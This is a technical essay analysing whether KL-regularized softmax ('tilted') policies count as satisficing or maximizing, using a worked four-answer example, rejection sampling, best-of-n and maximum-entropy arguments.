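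Giving its best answer, D, least often does not make the policy a satisficer. D's probability is low because of the reference, not because the other answers are good enough. With a uniform reference and the same β of 0.513, D's probability would be 59 percent. How moderate a tilted policy looks therefore depends partly on its reference.

### Poor answers keep some probability

The threshold satisficer and a pure maximizer never answer A, but a tilted policy gives A a nonzero probability at every finite β because exp(β·r(x)) is positive for every reward.

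In this respect the policy differs from both of the rules it is supposed to resemble. A satisficer has a reason to refuse whatever falls short of good enough, and Simon's seller would turn down an offer of $5,000 every time. A tilted policy still sometimes chooses A, which is therefore a second reason to deny that it satisfices, independent of how it behaves at high rewards. This also explains the word "softened", since a policy can strongly favor D and still choose A occasionally.

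The probability that softmax gives to worse actions can matter a great deal when choices repeat. Pitis describes an agent with two actions. The safe one gives a reward of 10 and halves the value of everything that follows, and the risky one gives a reward of −25 and doubles it. The best plan always takes the safe action and has a value of 20. But a softmax agent always gives the risky action some probability, and when β is below about 0.38, the equation for the agent's value, which includes a bonus for randomness, has no finite solution. A pure maximizer facing the same choices doesn't have this problem, so softening a maximizer can change more than how often it errs.

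### Does the plateau belong to the policy or to the reward?

The case so far assumes that rewards keep rising. If A instead scores 0 and every other answer scores 1, the tilted policy has a plateau, because, as GX-Chen and colleagues point out, two options with equal rewards keep their reference odds at every β. B, C and D stay in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1, as they do under the threshold satisficer. At β = 1 the tilted policy still answers A 27 percent of the time. At β = 5 that falls to 0.7 percent, and the policy is almost indistinguishable from the satisficer. Even the fifth answer, if it also scores 1, gets about 2 percent.

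Such flat rewards are common. GX-Chen and colleagues note that in training on problems with checkable answers, a correct answer usually scores 1 and an incorrect one 0. They also propose changing the reward so that the tilted policy treats good answers even more equally. They pick a threshold and, among the answers that reach it, choose one with a high reference probability as an anchor. Every other answer that reaches the threshold then receives the anchor's reward plus a bonus that exactly offsets its lower reference probability. With a threshold of 1 and B as the anchor, the tilted policy at β = 1 would give B, C and D 27.7 percent each and A 17.0 percent. This method changes the rewards but keeps the same formula for the policy.

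If the right reward can make a tilted policy imitate a satisficer, the lack of a plateau may be a fact about the reward rather than the policy. This objection is stronger because, as Ortega and colleagues remark, one can construct an objective that any given policy optimizes. If a policy gives some probability to every option the reference can produce, it is the tilted policy for the reward log(weight ratio)/β. The threshold satisficer is a limiting case, with a reward of log 2 for B, C and D at β = 1 and a reward for A that falls without bound.

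So saying that a rule softly maximizes something is nearly empty unless we name the reward in advance, as the score someone attached to the options before choosing a rule. Once that score is fixed, a tilted policy and a threshold satisficer differ in where they level off. The logarithm of the tilted policy's weight ratio is linear in the reward, so it levels off exactly where the reward does. The satisficer levels off at its aspiration level, even if the reward keeps rising.

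The lack of a plateau is thus a joint fact about the policy and the reward, but the policy's failure to supply one is a fact about the policy alone. That is enough for the softened-maximizer argument wherever rewards have no natural ceiling. Where the designer has already flattened the reward, the argument loses most of its force, since a designer who does this has put the standard of "good enough" into the score and left the rule with little to add. (Capping a reward and sampling from the top fraction of the reference are both ways to build in such a limit.)

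### Why β alone doesn't show how strong a tilt is

The size of β alone does not determine whether a tilted policy is a satisficer or a maximizer, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. If the four answers are scored on a percentage scale, with rewards of 0, 25, 50 and 100, the policy at β = 1 answers D practically every time. Recovering the original probabilities requires lowering β to 0.04.

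Pitis concludes that we can infer only the product of β and the reward scale from an agent's choices. A developer who tunes the scale of a learned reward and the KL coefficient separately is searching two dimensions when one is enough.

Ortega and colleagues show that even the optimal value of the objective can stay the same when the rewards and β change. At β = 1, that value is 1.64 for the four answers. Doubling every reward, subtracting 1.64 from each and setting β to 0.5 changes the rewards to −1.64, 0.36, 2.36 and 6.36, but the probabilities and the optimal value stay the same. An observer therefore could not tell from the choices and that value which description was true.

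KL divergence is a better measure of the tilt's strength, since it depends only on the two policies. The tilted policy for the four answers at β = 1 is 1.07 nats from its reference. But β and the scale don't determine the divergence on their own, so the same settings can produce a mild tilt on one set of options and an extreme one on another. Adding E, with a reward of 10, raises the divergence at the same β to 4.42 nats, because E's reward outweighs the larger KL penalty.

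A developer could instead cap the divergence and let β adjust, as in a version of the problem that Gottwald and Braun study. If the cap stays at 1.07 nats when E becomes available, β has to drop to about 0.45, and the policy gives E about 35 percent of the time rather than 97.7 percent. A cap on divergence limits how far a single extraordinary reward can shift the policy, which a fixed penalty does not. The cap still produces no plateau, because the policy that meets it is also a tilted policy.

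### What follows under each definition of satisficing

The argument holds under the plateau definition. When β is above zero, acceptable options with different rewards have different weight ratios, so a tilted policy can satisfice only if all acceptable options have the same reward.

This argument is weaker against the stopping-rule definition. It rules out a search that draws from the reference with a fixed aspiration level, but not one whose level changes. The formula does, however, lack a point at which choice settles. In the standard account that Tamatsukuri and Takahashi formalize, an agent that has found an action above its aspiration level stops exploring and keeps choosing that action. A tilted policy at β = 1 keeps answering A about one time in ten, no matter how often it has already answered D.

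The argument doesn't apply if satisficing only requires an average reward of at least L. With L at 1.5, every β above about 0.46 qualifies, because the variance identity implies that average reward never falls as β rises. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) calls satisficing and Boltzmann choice equivalent, based on a condition on average reward. But full maximization also meets a minimum average. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* represents this kind of satisficing as a target range whose upper end is the highest achievable value.

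The ε-optimality definition gives a split result. A tilted policy fails it unless ε covers the whole range of rewards, because the policy never excludes A. On average, though, the policy does come close to the best. Always choosing the best option gives an objective J of max r − (1/β)·log[1/π0(best)]. The tilted policy has the highest J of any policy, and its expected reward is at least as high as its J, so

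E[r] ≥ max r − (1/β)·log[1/π0(best)]

For a uniform reference over n options, the shortfall is at most (log n)/β, the one-step case of a bound that Pitis states. In the four-answer example, the inequality allows a shortfall of 3.00 at β = 1 and 1.50 at β = 2, while the actual shortfalls are 1.29 and 0.16. A tilted policy is therefore ε-optimal on average, and ε shrinks toward zero as β grows, as one would expect of a softened maximizer.

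## Sampling until an option is accepted

The strongest reason to call a tilted policy satisficing is that an agent can follow it without ranking its options or computing any probabilities. It only has to look at options one at a time and stop at the first one that passes a test. In Ortega and colleagues' procedure, an "aspiration level" sets how difficult the test is. They present the procedure as a middle ground between theories that treat bounded rationality as a kind of optimization and theories that reject optimization altogether.

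### The procedure and why it works

The agent needs the reference policy only as a source of random options, much as a language model gives another answer each time someone runs it. Write U* for the aspiration level. The agent then follows three steps:

1. Draw an option x from the reference policy.
2. Accept x with probability min{1, exp(β·[r(x) − U*])}.
3. After a rejection, return to step 1.

With β = 1 and U* = 4, the agent accepts D whenever it comes up, C about 13.5 percent of the time, B 5 percent and A 1.8 percent.

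Statisticians call this rejection sampling, and *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces it to a 1951 paper by von Neumann. The 2023 paper also warns that many papers on language models use the same name for best-of-n sampling, a different procedure that draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward.

To prove that the accepted option follows the tilted policy, suppose U* is at least as high as every reward. The exponent is then never positive, so the min has no effect. The probability that a single draw produces x and that the agent accepts it is

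π0(x)·exp(β·r(x))·exp(−β·U*)

Summing over all options gives the probability that a draw ends the search:

p = Z·exp(−β·U*)

After a rejection the agent starts over, so the probability that the search ends with x is the first expression divided by the second. The factor exp(−β·U*) cancels, leaving π0(x)·exp(β·r(x))/Z, which is the tilted policy.

The number of draws follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/p, or exp(β·U*)/Z. In the example this is 54.6/5.154, or about 10.6 draws.

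### How much the agent has to inspect

Ortega and colleagues use the example of finding the longest straw. Anyone can measure a handful of straws and pick the longest, but in a huge, disordered pile there is no obviously better method than pulling out straws at random until one is long enough. They also note that "this straw is long enough" is a statement about one straw, whereas calling it the longest makes a claim about every straw in the pile. An agent that only needs an option that is good enough can also test many options in parallel and return any that pass.

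In their simulation, an agent chooses among a million policies whose utilities are the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. As β increases, the average utility of the chosen policy rises more and more slowly, while the number of policies inspected grows roughly in proportion to β. At β = 10, the formula for this set-up gives about 19 inspections and an average utility of 0.89, compared with 0.33 for a policy picked at random.

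With four answers, the procedure takes 10.6 draws on average, many of them repeats, whereas looking at each answer once would take four. Sampling takes less work only when there are many options, because the average number of draws depends on how the reference spreads its probability over rewards, not on how many options there are. If D stood for 1,000 differently worded answers, each with a reward of 4 and a reference probability of 0.00005, the average would still be 10.6 draws. Ortega and colleagues prove more generally that dividing options more finely does not change the chance of acceptance.

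The expected number of draws, 10.6, is also the weight ratio of D at β = 1. When U* equals the highest reward, both quantities are exp(β·max r)/Z, so the more strongly a tilted policy favours its best option, the longer an agent has to sample. Testing options in parallel takes less time but doesn't reduce the number of tests. For a 99 percent chance that at least one draw passes, the agent needs a batch of 47.

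In their introduction, Ortega and colleagues say that the agent draws without replacement, so a rejected option can't come up again, but their proof treats every draw as coming from the full reference policy. The difference is negligible among a million equally likely policies but matters for small sets. Among the four answers, drawing without replacement at β = 1 and U* = 4 gives probabilities of 0.016, 0.041, 0.097 and 0.846. The last is the probability of picking D, which is only 53 percent under the tilted policy.

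The claim about logic is also weaker than it first appears, because the agent can avoid comparing all the options only if it is given an upper bound on their rewards. Each test concerns one option, but the proof requires U* to be at least as high as the reward of every option. In the simulation, utilities lie between 0 and 1 by construction, so the agent can meet this requirement by setting U* to 1. Without a known upper bound, an agent can't tell whether its U* is high enough unless it knows something about the options it hasn't seen.

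### A target that cancels

Raising U* from 4 to 5 divides every acceptance probability by e, or about 2.72. When the agent draws D, it now accepts it only 37 percent of the time, although nothing better exists. It needs 28.8 draws on average, but its probability of ending with each option is unchanged.

| β | Average draws, U* = 4 | Average draws, U* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 10.6 | 28.8 |
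| 2 | 18.6 | 137.7 |

Braun and Ortega (2014) point out in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality and ε-Optimality* that the average number of draws grows exponentially with β when the target is above the best reward. When the target equals the best reward, the average levels off at one divided by the best option's reference probability, which is 20 draws for D.

The most serious objection to calling U* an aspiration level is that raising it doesn't change which answers the agent ends up with. A threshold satisficer that raises its level from 1 to 2 stops choosing B and earns more, but an agent that raises U* from 4 to 5 only discards more answers before accepting one.

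*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents SITAlign, a method that maximizes one reward, such as helpfulness, while requiring others, such as harmlessness, to reach set thresholds. On a dataset of safety-related questions, it beat the leading method for balancing several objectives by 22.3 percent in helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4, while meeting the harmlessness threshold. SITAlign satisfices only on the secondary rewards. Unlike raising U* above the best reward, raising one of these thresholds can exclude answers that previously passed.

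A defender of the satisficing view could say that U* measures search effort and that the KL term in J charges the agent for this effort. There is some support for this. When U* equals the highest reward, the formula for the average number of draws gives

(1/β)·log Z = max r − (1/β)·log(average draws)

The left side is the highest attainable value of J. At β = 1 it is 1.64, which is the best reward, 4, minus log 10.6. The tilted policy's J is therefore the best reward minus a penalty that grows with the expected number of draws.

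The KL term alone does not measure how many draws this procedure takes. KL divergence is the average of log(weight ratio) under the tilted policy, which is 1.07 in the example. The logarithm of the average number of draws is the largest log(weight ratio), which is 2.36. If U* is set to 5, this logarithm rises to 3.36, while J and its KL term stay the same. Maximizing J therefore does not, in general, minimize the average number of draws.

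### Setting the target below the best reward

Ortega and colleagues set U* to the highest reward because that is the most efficient value that still gives the right distribution. They rule out lower values because exp(β·[r(x) − U*]) would then exceed 1 for the best options and could not be a probability in their model of search. The min in the acceptance rule therefore matters only if an agent uses a lower value anyway. In that case, it caps the acceptance probability at 1, which changes the distribution of the agent's choices.

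| U* (β = 1) | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | D (reward 4) | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.439 | 0.219 | 0.073 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.397 | 0.132 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0.146 | 0.238 | 0.323 | 0.293 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 0.097 | 0.158 | 0.215 | 0.530 | 10.6 |

At U* = 1, the agent accepts B, C and D every time and A 37 percent of the time. B, C and D each have a weight ratio of 1.46 and A has 0.54, so the policy has a plateau that begins at the target. Raising D's reward from 4 to 400 would not change any of the probabilities in that row.

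Raising β while keeping U* at 1 lowers the probability of A to 0.119 at β = 2 and 0.007 at β = 5, without changing the plateau. As β goes to infinity, the rule becomes the threshold satisficer with an aspiration level of 1. With U* at 4, the same limit gives an agent that always answers D.

So U* does set a standard of "good enough", but only in the range that Ortega and colleagues exclude. The clipped rule is also equivalent to exact sampling with a different reward, because

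min{1, exp(β·[r(x) − U*])} = exp(β·[min{r(x), U*} − U*])

The agent follows the tilted policy for a reward capped at U*. This fits the earlier finding that a tilted policy levels off exactly where its reward does.

Engineers use the clipped rule to save computing power. *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (2021) introduces it as quasi-rejection sampling, for cases where nobody knows an upper bound on the ratio between the target distribution and the source of samples, or even whether one exists. *disco* (2023), a software toolkit for controlling language models, includes the method. According to its description, raising the cutoff can never make the match to the target distribution worse, though it means more rejections. With the four answers, the share of probability that would have to move to turn the clipped policy into the tilted one falls from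 54 percent at U* = 0 to 46, 40 and 24 percent at U* = 1, 2 and 3, and to zero at U* = 4.

In *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026) lower the target for the same reason. They work with diffusion models, which build an output in many small steps, and apply an acceptance test at every step. A safe upper bound on reward is often far above anything the model produces, so exact sampling would reject nearly everything. They instead learn a lower target, which can change with the partly built output, and limit how often a candidate's estimated value exceeds it. In a two-dimensional test problem, their method made 12.5 times fewer calls to the model than exact rejection sampling and gave similar results.

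Madhow and colleagues prove bounds on how far the clipped choices are from the exact ones, and treat that distance as an error to keep small. A satisficer would instead regard the plateau that clipping creates as the purpose of the rule.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) studies a related limit, in which an agent has only N draws to approximate a policy whose weight ratios never exceed M. The sampling error shrinks exponentially in N/M, so the agent can come close to the policy as long as the policy doesn't favour any option too strongly.

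### A fresh threshold on every draw

The best reply on behalf of the satisficing view is that the threshold is hidden in the randomness of the acceptance step. A computer accepts x with a given probability by drawing a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and checking whether u is at most exp(β·[r(x) − U*]). Taking logarithms and rearranging turns this check into

r(x) ≥ U* + ln(u)/β

The right side is a threshold, and the agent accepts x exactly when the reward reaches it. Since ln(u) is negative, the threshold is always below U*. On average it is 1/β below, so with U* = 4 and β = 1 the mean threshold is 3. The agent is therefore a satisficer with a sharp threshold, but it draws a new threshold for each option it samples.

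One can also write the whole policy as a mixture of ordinary threshold satisficers. In the example, a threshold between 2 and 4 admits the same answers as a threshold of 4, so only four levels matter. For any t up to U*, the random threshold is at or below t with probability exp(β·[t − U*]). Setting U* = 4 gives the third column below.

| Threshold | Answers that reach it | Chance of this threshold on one draw | Share of final choices |
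|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C, D | 0.018 | 0.194 |
| 1 | B, C, D | 0.031 | 0.167 |
| 2 | C, D | 0.086 | 0.181 |
| 4 | D | 0.865 | 0.458 |

The last two columns differ because a low threshold is easier to reach. Any answer meets a threshold of 0, but only one draw in twenty meets a threshold of 4. The final column is each chance in the third column multiplied by the reference probability of reaching that threshold (1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05), then rescaled so that the results sum to 1.

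For a general proof, list the distinct rewards in increasing order as r₁, r₂ and so on, and let S(rₖ) be the reference probability of a reward of at least rₖ. Give the threshold satisficer with level rₖ the weight

[exp(β·rₖ) − exp(β·rₖ₋₁)]·S(rₖ)/Z

and for the lowest level replace the bracket with exp(β·r₁). A satisficer with level rₖ chooses an acceptable option x with probability π0(x)/S(rₖ). When we multiply by the weights and add over all the levels that x reaches, S(rₖ) cancels. The brackets then collapse to exp(β·r(x)), because each one subtracts what the previous one added. The total is π0(x)·exp(β·r(x))/Z, the tilted policy. U* doesn't appear in the weights, so the mixture is the same for every valid target.

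Statisticians have long used the same idea. *Slice Sampling* describes drawing points uniformly from the region under a curve. Given a point's height, its horizontal position is uniformly distributed over the places where the curve is higher. When the reference is uniform, the height is the threshold, and the places where the curve exceeds it are the acceptable options.

The mixture also shows how β changes the agent's standards.

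| β | Threshold 0 | Threshold 1 | Threshold 2 | Threshold 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.564 | 0.183 | 0.121 | 0.132 |
| 1 | 0.194 | 0.167 | 0.181 | 0.458 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.020 | 0.059 | 0.915 |

At β = 0.5, more than half of the choices are made with a threshold that any answer meets, while at β = 2, more than nine in ten are made with a threshold that only the best answer meets. If anything in the formula corresponds to how much the agent demands, it is β, not the quantity that Ortega and colleagues call the aspiration level.

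This result depends on the agent drawing a new threshold each time. If it instead draws one threshold from the third column of the earlier table and keeps sampling until an answer reaches it, it chooses A, B, C and D with probabilities of 0.009, 0.024, 0.076 and 0.890, because it can no longer replace a high threshold with a lower one. U* also no longer cancels. With U* = 5, the threshold is above 4 in 63 percent of cases, and in those cases the search never ends.

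An agent can keep a single threshold and still follow the tilted policy if it draws that threshold according to the shares in the final column. This takes 10.6 draws on average, the same as redrawing the threshold with U* = 4. But to compute the shares, the agent has to know how often the reference policy produces each level of reward. Redrawing has the advantage of not requiring this knowledge.

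### Whether the random threshold is an aspiration

Economists already use the word "satisficing" for agents with random thresholds. Kovach and Ülkü (2020), in *Satisficing with a variable threshold*, study an agent who draws one threshold for each menu, searches the menu in a fixed order and takes the first option that reaches the threshold. If none does, the agent chooses nothing. Because the threshold stays the same throughout the search, the model is closer to the agent who holds out than to the one who redraws.

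Kovach and Ülkü also prove that their model is a special case of random utility, in which an agent draws a preference ranking at random and picks the option it ranks highest. Aguiar and colleagues prove the same of satisficing with a fixed standard and a random search order, if the distribution of search orders is the same for every menu. An agent who settles for an acceptable option can therefore make the same choices as one who maximizes a randomly drawn preference.

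A random target doesn't show that an agent satisfices, either. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, prove that an agent who obeys the standard axioms for maximizing expected utility could equally be maximizing the probability of meeting an uncertain target. Utility, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, can be read as the probability that an outcome meets the target. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility without Utility*, had earlier interpreted the expected utility of a gamble as the probability that it outperforms another, independent gamble.

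The acceptance probability exp(β·[r(x) − U*]) can likewise be read as the chance that x reaches the random threshold. An agent that picked the answer most likely to reach the threshold would always pick D. The sampling agent instead takes any answer that reaches the threshold on that draw, which is close to what Bordley and LiCalzi mean by satisficing. The sampling procedure can therefore reasonably be called satisficing under the stopping-rule definition, provided the definition allows the threshold to change at random between draws.

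Simon's aspiration levels also change, but in response to experience. His house seller lowers the price after a run of poor offers. The sampling agent's threshold changes regardless of earlier draws, so the agent may reject C on one draw and accept A on the next, or accept an answer it rejected a moment earlier.

U* also has to be at least as high as the highest available reward. Suppose a fifth answer, E, becomes available, with a reward of 10 and a reference probability of 0.01. If the agent keeps U* at 4, it treats D and E as equally acceptable and chooses E 9.7 percent of the time. An agent with a fixed standard would behave this way, but it would no longer follow the tilted policy. To follow that policy, the agent has to raise U* to at least 10. With U* at 10, it chooses E 97.7 percent of the time, and 97.5 percent of all its choices come from thresholds that only E's reward meets. When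 the agent draws D, it now accepts it only about one time in 400, although it accepted D every time before E became available.

Aguiar and Kimya allow a satisficer's threshold to depend on the menu, so their definition doesn't rule out a standard that rises when a better option appears. But their threshold is deterministic for a given menu, so every option above it is equally acceptable. If the threshold is instead random and spread over the whole range of rewards, a higher reward always means a higher chance of acceptance. This is a mixture of satisficers, each with an acceptance probability that is flat above its own threshold. Because the thresholds differ, the average acceptance probability has no flat region.

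The mixture argument also applies to too many rules. Any policy whose weight ratio never falls as reward rises is a mixture of threshold satisficers, by the same proof with the policy's own weight ratios in place of exp(β·r)/Z. This includes a rule that chooses in proportion to reference probability times reward. It also includes a pure maximizer, which is the mixture with all its weight on the highest threshold, so if every mixture of satisficers satisficed, always answering D would count as satisficing.

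An agent could therefore produce these choices by sampling until it accepts an option, but this procedure doesn't set a level of reward that counts as enough. A reward is certain to pass every test only if it is at or above U*, and U* must be at least the maximum reward.

### Best-of-n sampling

A system can limit how many options it inspects without using a threshold. In best-of-n, for example, it returns the highest-scoring of n answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, describe this method as one of the most widely used ways to improve a language model's answers without retraining it.

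With n = 4, all four draws are A with probability 0.5⁴, or 0.063. All four are A or B with probability 0.8⁴, or 0.410, so B is the best answer drawn with probability 0.410 − 0.063, or 0.347. The same calculation gives 0.405 for C and 0.185 for D, and the mean reward is 1.90. The system always returns the best answer it has drawn, but it has no minimum standard, so it returns A if all four draws are A.

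Best-of-n maximizes over a small sample, and the size of the sample makes it moderate. It uses only the order of the rewards, so raising D's reward from 4 to 400 has no effect. No answer can become more than n times as likely as it was under the reference, because it has to appear among the n draws. The tilted policy responds far more strongly to an extraordinary reward, even though it looks like satisficing and best-of-n openly maximizes. With E available at a reward of 10, the tilted policy at β = 1 returns it 97.7 percent of the time, compared with 3.9 percent for best-of-4.

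That protection weakens as the sample grows. Best-of-100 returns E 63 percent of the time.

Some methods fall between the two procedures. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses one of them, soft best-of-n. Like best-of-n, this method draws a fixed number of answers, but it then picks one at random, using their estimated rewards to set the probabilities, so it can return a worse answer than the best one it has drawn.

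A system can also use a stopping threshold to maximize. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats each new answer as a box that takes compute to open, as in the Pandora's box problem from search theory. After each answer, the system either keeps the best one so far or generates another. It doesn't know the distribution of rewards in advance, so it estimates the best stopping threshold as it goes. In tests on two datasets of user requests, this method matched the reward of best-of-n with 15 to 35 percent fewer answers on average. The threshold has a definite value and changes what the system does, but its purpose is to get the most reward after accounting for the compute used in the search.

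## Aiming for a satisfactory average reward

An agent can settle for less than the best by requiring only that its average reward reach some level, without judging whether any single answer is good enough. It otherwise stays as close as possible to the reference policy. The resulting policy is again a tilted policy, so β can represent the average reward the agent requires.

### The smallest departure from the reference

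Let *a* be the required average reward. Among all policies with E[r] ≥ *a*, we want the one with the smallest KL divergence from the reference policy π0. If π0 already averages at least *a*, it is the solution. If *a* lies between π0's mean reward and the highest reward, some β gives the tilted policy a mean of *a*, because the mean rises continuously with β.

To see that this tilted policy is the answer, rearrange the identity behind the formula for πβ. For every policy π,

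KL(π ‖ π0) = KL(π ‖ πβ) + β·E[r] − log Z

For the tilted policy, the first term on the right is zero and the divergence is β·a − log Z. Any other policy that meets the requirement has a positive first term and an E[r] of at least a, so its divergence from the reference is larger. β is the Lagrange multiplier for the requirement, which is the rate at which the smallest possible divergence grows as a rises.

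| Required average | β | KL from reference (nats) | Probability of A | Probability of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or less | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.050 |
| 1.2 | 0.299 | 0.064 | 0.372 | 0.123 |
| 1.6 | 0.513 | 0.228 | 0.276 | 0.215 |
| 2.0 | 0.693 | 0.470 | 0.200 | 0.320 |
| 3.0 | 1.144 | 1.381 | 0.064 | 0.625 |
| 4.0 | infinite | 2.996 | 0 | 1 |

The threshold satisficer with an aspiration level of 1 also averages 1.6, but its divergence from the reference is 0.693 nats, about three times that of the tilted policy. The extra 0.465 nats exactly equal the satisficer's divergence from the tilted policy. Most of the difference comes from eliminating A, which makes up half of the reference's answers.

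That doesn't make the satisficer wasteful, because it solves a different problem. Suppose the requirement is that every answer, not just the average, must reach the aspiration level. Let S be the reference probability of an acceptable answer. Then for any policy π that gives only acceptable answers,

KL(π ‖ π0) = KL(π ‖ threshold satisficer) + log(1/S)

The smallest possible divergence is log(1/S), which is log 2 in the example, and only the threshold satisficer achieves it. Each rule therefore diverges from the reference as little as its requirement allows.

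### From Simon's threshold to Boltzmann choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, a paper on how robots can infer what people want from what they do, justifies modelling people with softmax by constraining their average reward. Its appendix starts from Simon's idea that people pick an option above some satisfactory threshold, and represents this by setting a person's expected reward equal to max r − ε, where ε is the expected error. Many distributions have that average, so the appendix picks the one with the highest entropy (the most spread out) to avoid assuming anything else about the person.

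This distribution is the Boltzmann distribution, by a result the paper takes from the physicist Edwin Jaynes. Maximizing entropy is the same as minimizing KL divergence from a uniform reference, so this is the previous section's problem with the requirement written as an equality. Each ε corresponds to one β, and β falls as ε grows. The paper concludes from this correspondence that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent.

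The appendix's derivation is correct, but it applies the threshold to the average reward, whereas Simon applied it to individual options. Maximizing entropy subject to Simon's version gives a uniform choice among the acceptable options, which is the threshold satisficer. The maximum-entropy principle therefore gives no reason to prefer softmax to threshold satisficing.

Requiring the average to equal the threshold also means that β must be negative whenever the threshold is below the average from random choice, which makes lower-reward answers more likely. Choosing uniformly at random among the four answers gives an average of 1.75. A threshold of 1.6 therefore requires a β of about −0.07, and the person chooses A 28 percent of the time and D only 21 percent. The paper allows negative β to describe people who do worse than chance, but it makes little sense as a description of satisficing,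 because someone content with 1.6 has no reason to avoid getting 1.75.

Without the entropy assumption, aiming for a satisfactory average does not lead to softmax either. Allahverdyan, Galstyan and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Decision Making via Entropy Minimization*, study an agent that also gives up a fixed amount of expected utility but makes its choice as concentrated as possible. They obtain ε-greedy choice, which takes the best action all but a small share of the time. Among the four answers, the most concentrated way to average 3.6 is to answer D nine times in ten and A otherwise. A softmax policy with the same average answers A only 1.5 percent of the time. Allahverdyan and colleagues likewise find that their agent gives costly events a non-negligible probability.

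Maximum entropy is a sensible rule for an observer who knows only a person's average reward. It is a reason to predict that person's choices with softmax, but we can't infer from it whether the person was aiming for a satisfactory average.

### How close the average comes to the best

A requirement on the average can also be relative to the best option, as in the ε-optimality definition of satisficing. Braun and Ortega aim to connect tilted policies to agents that are content with any action within ε of the optimum. Their central theorem is the earlier bound on the average shortfall, which is (log M)/β for a uniform reference over M options. They conclude that, for any ε, once β reaches (log M)/ε, "any decision taken yields a utility within epsilon of the optimum." The theorem doesn't support this, because it bounds only the average shortfall and not the shortfall of each decision.

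The four answers with a uniform reference are a counterexample. For ε = 1, the required β is log 4, or 1.386. At this β the weights of A, B, C and D are 1, 4, 16 and 256, so the policy gives D with probability 256/277, or 92.4 percent. The average shortfall is only 0.17, well inside the limit, but the other 7.6 percent of decisions fall short by at least 2.

A weaker claim about single decisions does hold. Since Z is at least as large as the best option's term, π0(best)·exp(β·max r), the probability of falling short by t or more is at most

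exp(−β·t)/π0(best)

With a uniform reference over the four answers, a β of 3 is enough to keep the probability of a shortfall of 2 or more below 1%, but no finite β brings it to zero. A tilted policy can therefore be nearly optimal almost always, but not always, whereas a strictly ε-optimal rule never falls more than ε short of the maximum reward.

Braun and Ortega also prove a tighter bound for options whose utilities differ by at least 1, as ranks do. If the reference is also uniform, the average shortfall is at most exp(−β) times the range of utilities. At β = 2, the average shortfall among the four answers is at most 0.54, compared with 0.69 from the general theorem.

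Another of their theorems covers an opponent who removes options after the agent has fixed its probabilities. Suppose the agent uses the original reference and β = 1, and the opponent deletes D. The agent then chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.21, 0.34 and 0.46, and its average reward is 1.25, when the best remaining reward is 2. The theorem guarantees a shortfall of at most 1.90. An agent that had put all its probability on D would have none on the remaining options. The tilted policy limits the loss because it already favoured C over B and B over A, which is more like a cautious maximizer's hedging than a satisficer's acceptance of any good enough option.

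### The same policy as a maximizer on a budget

The identity used to find the smallest divergence can also be solved for reward:

β·E[r] = KL(π ‖ π0) − KL(π ‖ πβ) + log Z

Now suppose the agent maximizes average reward while departing from the reference by at most 0.228 nats. The first term on the right is then at most 0.228, and the second can only reduce the total. The highest average reward is therefore 1.6, and only the tilted policy with β = 0.513 reaches it.

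The policy that makes the smallest change needed to average a reward of 1.6 also earns the highest average reward possible within a KL divergence of 0.228 nats, and it maximizes J at β = 0.513. Someone watching the agent choose among these four answers can't tell which of the three problems it is solving, however long they watch. This is the main objection to reading a tilted policy as an agent that aims for a satisfactory average reward.

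If duality refutes the claim that the policy must be satisficing, it equally refutes the claim that the policy must be maximizing under a constraint. The two descriptions imply different behavior only when the situation changes and the agent has to decide what to hold fixed.

### Changing the rewards

Adding a constant to every reward separates these agents, just as it separated a tilted policy from a threshold satisficer. If every reward rises by 1, the reference averages 1.8. An agent with β fixed at 0.513 and an agent with a budget of 0.228 nats both keep the same policy and now average 2.6. An agent that aims for an average of at least 1.6 already gets more than that from the reference, so it returns to the reference and stops favouring reward.

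The remaining agents respond differently to other changes. In the table, all agents start with the same policy, and each entry is the probability that the agent chooses the best available answer. The last column adds the fifth answer, E, which has a reward of 10 and a reference probability of 0.01.

| What the agent holds fixed | Original rewards | Every reward plus 1 | Every reward doubled | E added |
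|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.513 | 22% | 22% | 55% | 49% |
| KL budget of 0.228 nats | 22% | 22% | 22% | 11% |
| Average no more than 2.4 below the best | 22% | 22% | 56% | 71% |
| Average of at least 1.6 | 22% | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The row with an average tied to the best reward corresponds to the agent in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, except that it uses the original reference instead of a uniform one. Its threshold is max r − ε, which rises when the best option improves. This agent responds even more strongly to E than the agent with a fixed β does, so it is hard to say that it had found a satisfactory level before E appeared.

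The agent with a fixed aspiration still gives E more than its reference share of 1 percent, because shifting a little probability to E raises the average reward a lot. But as E's reward grows, the agent can reach its aspiration while choosing E less often. At a reward of 20, E's share is 3.8 percent. At about 81, the reference alone averages 1.6, enough to meet the aspiration, so E's share falls back to 1 percent. Under a fixed β, E's share would keep rising with its reward.

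Pitis derives softmax from the condition that the odds between two options depend only on the gap between their rewards. The agent with a fixed aspiration violates this condition. When every reward rises by 1, the gap between A and B stays the same, but the odds change from roughly even to 5:3 in favour of A. The agent's choices on each menu fit a softmax formula with some β, but no single β fits every menu.

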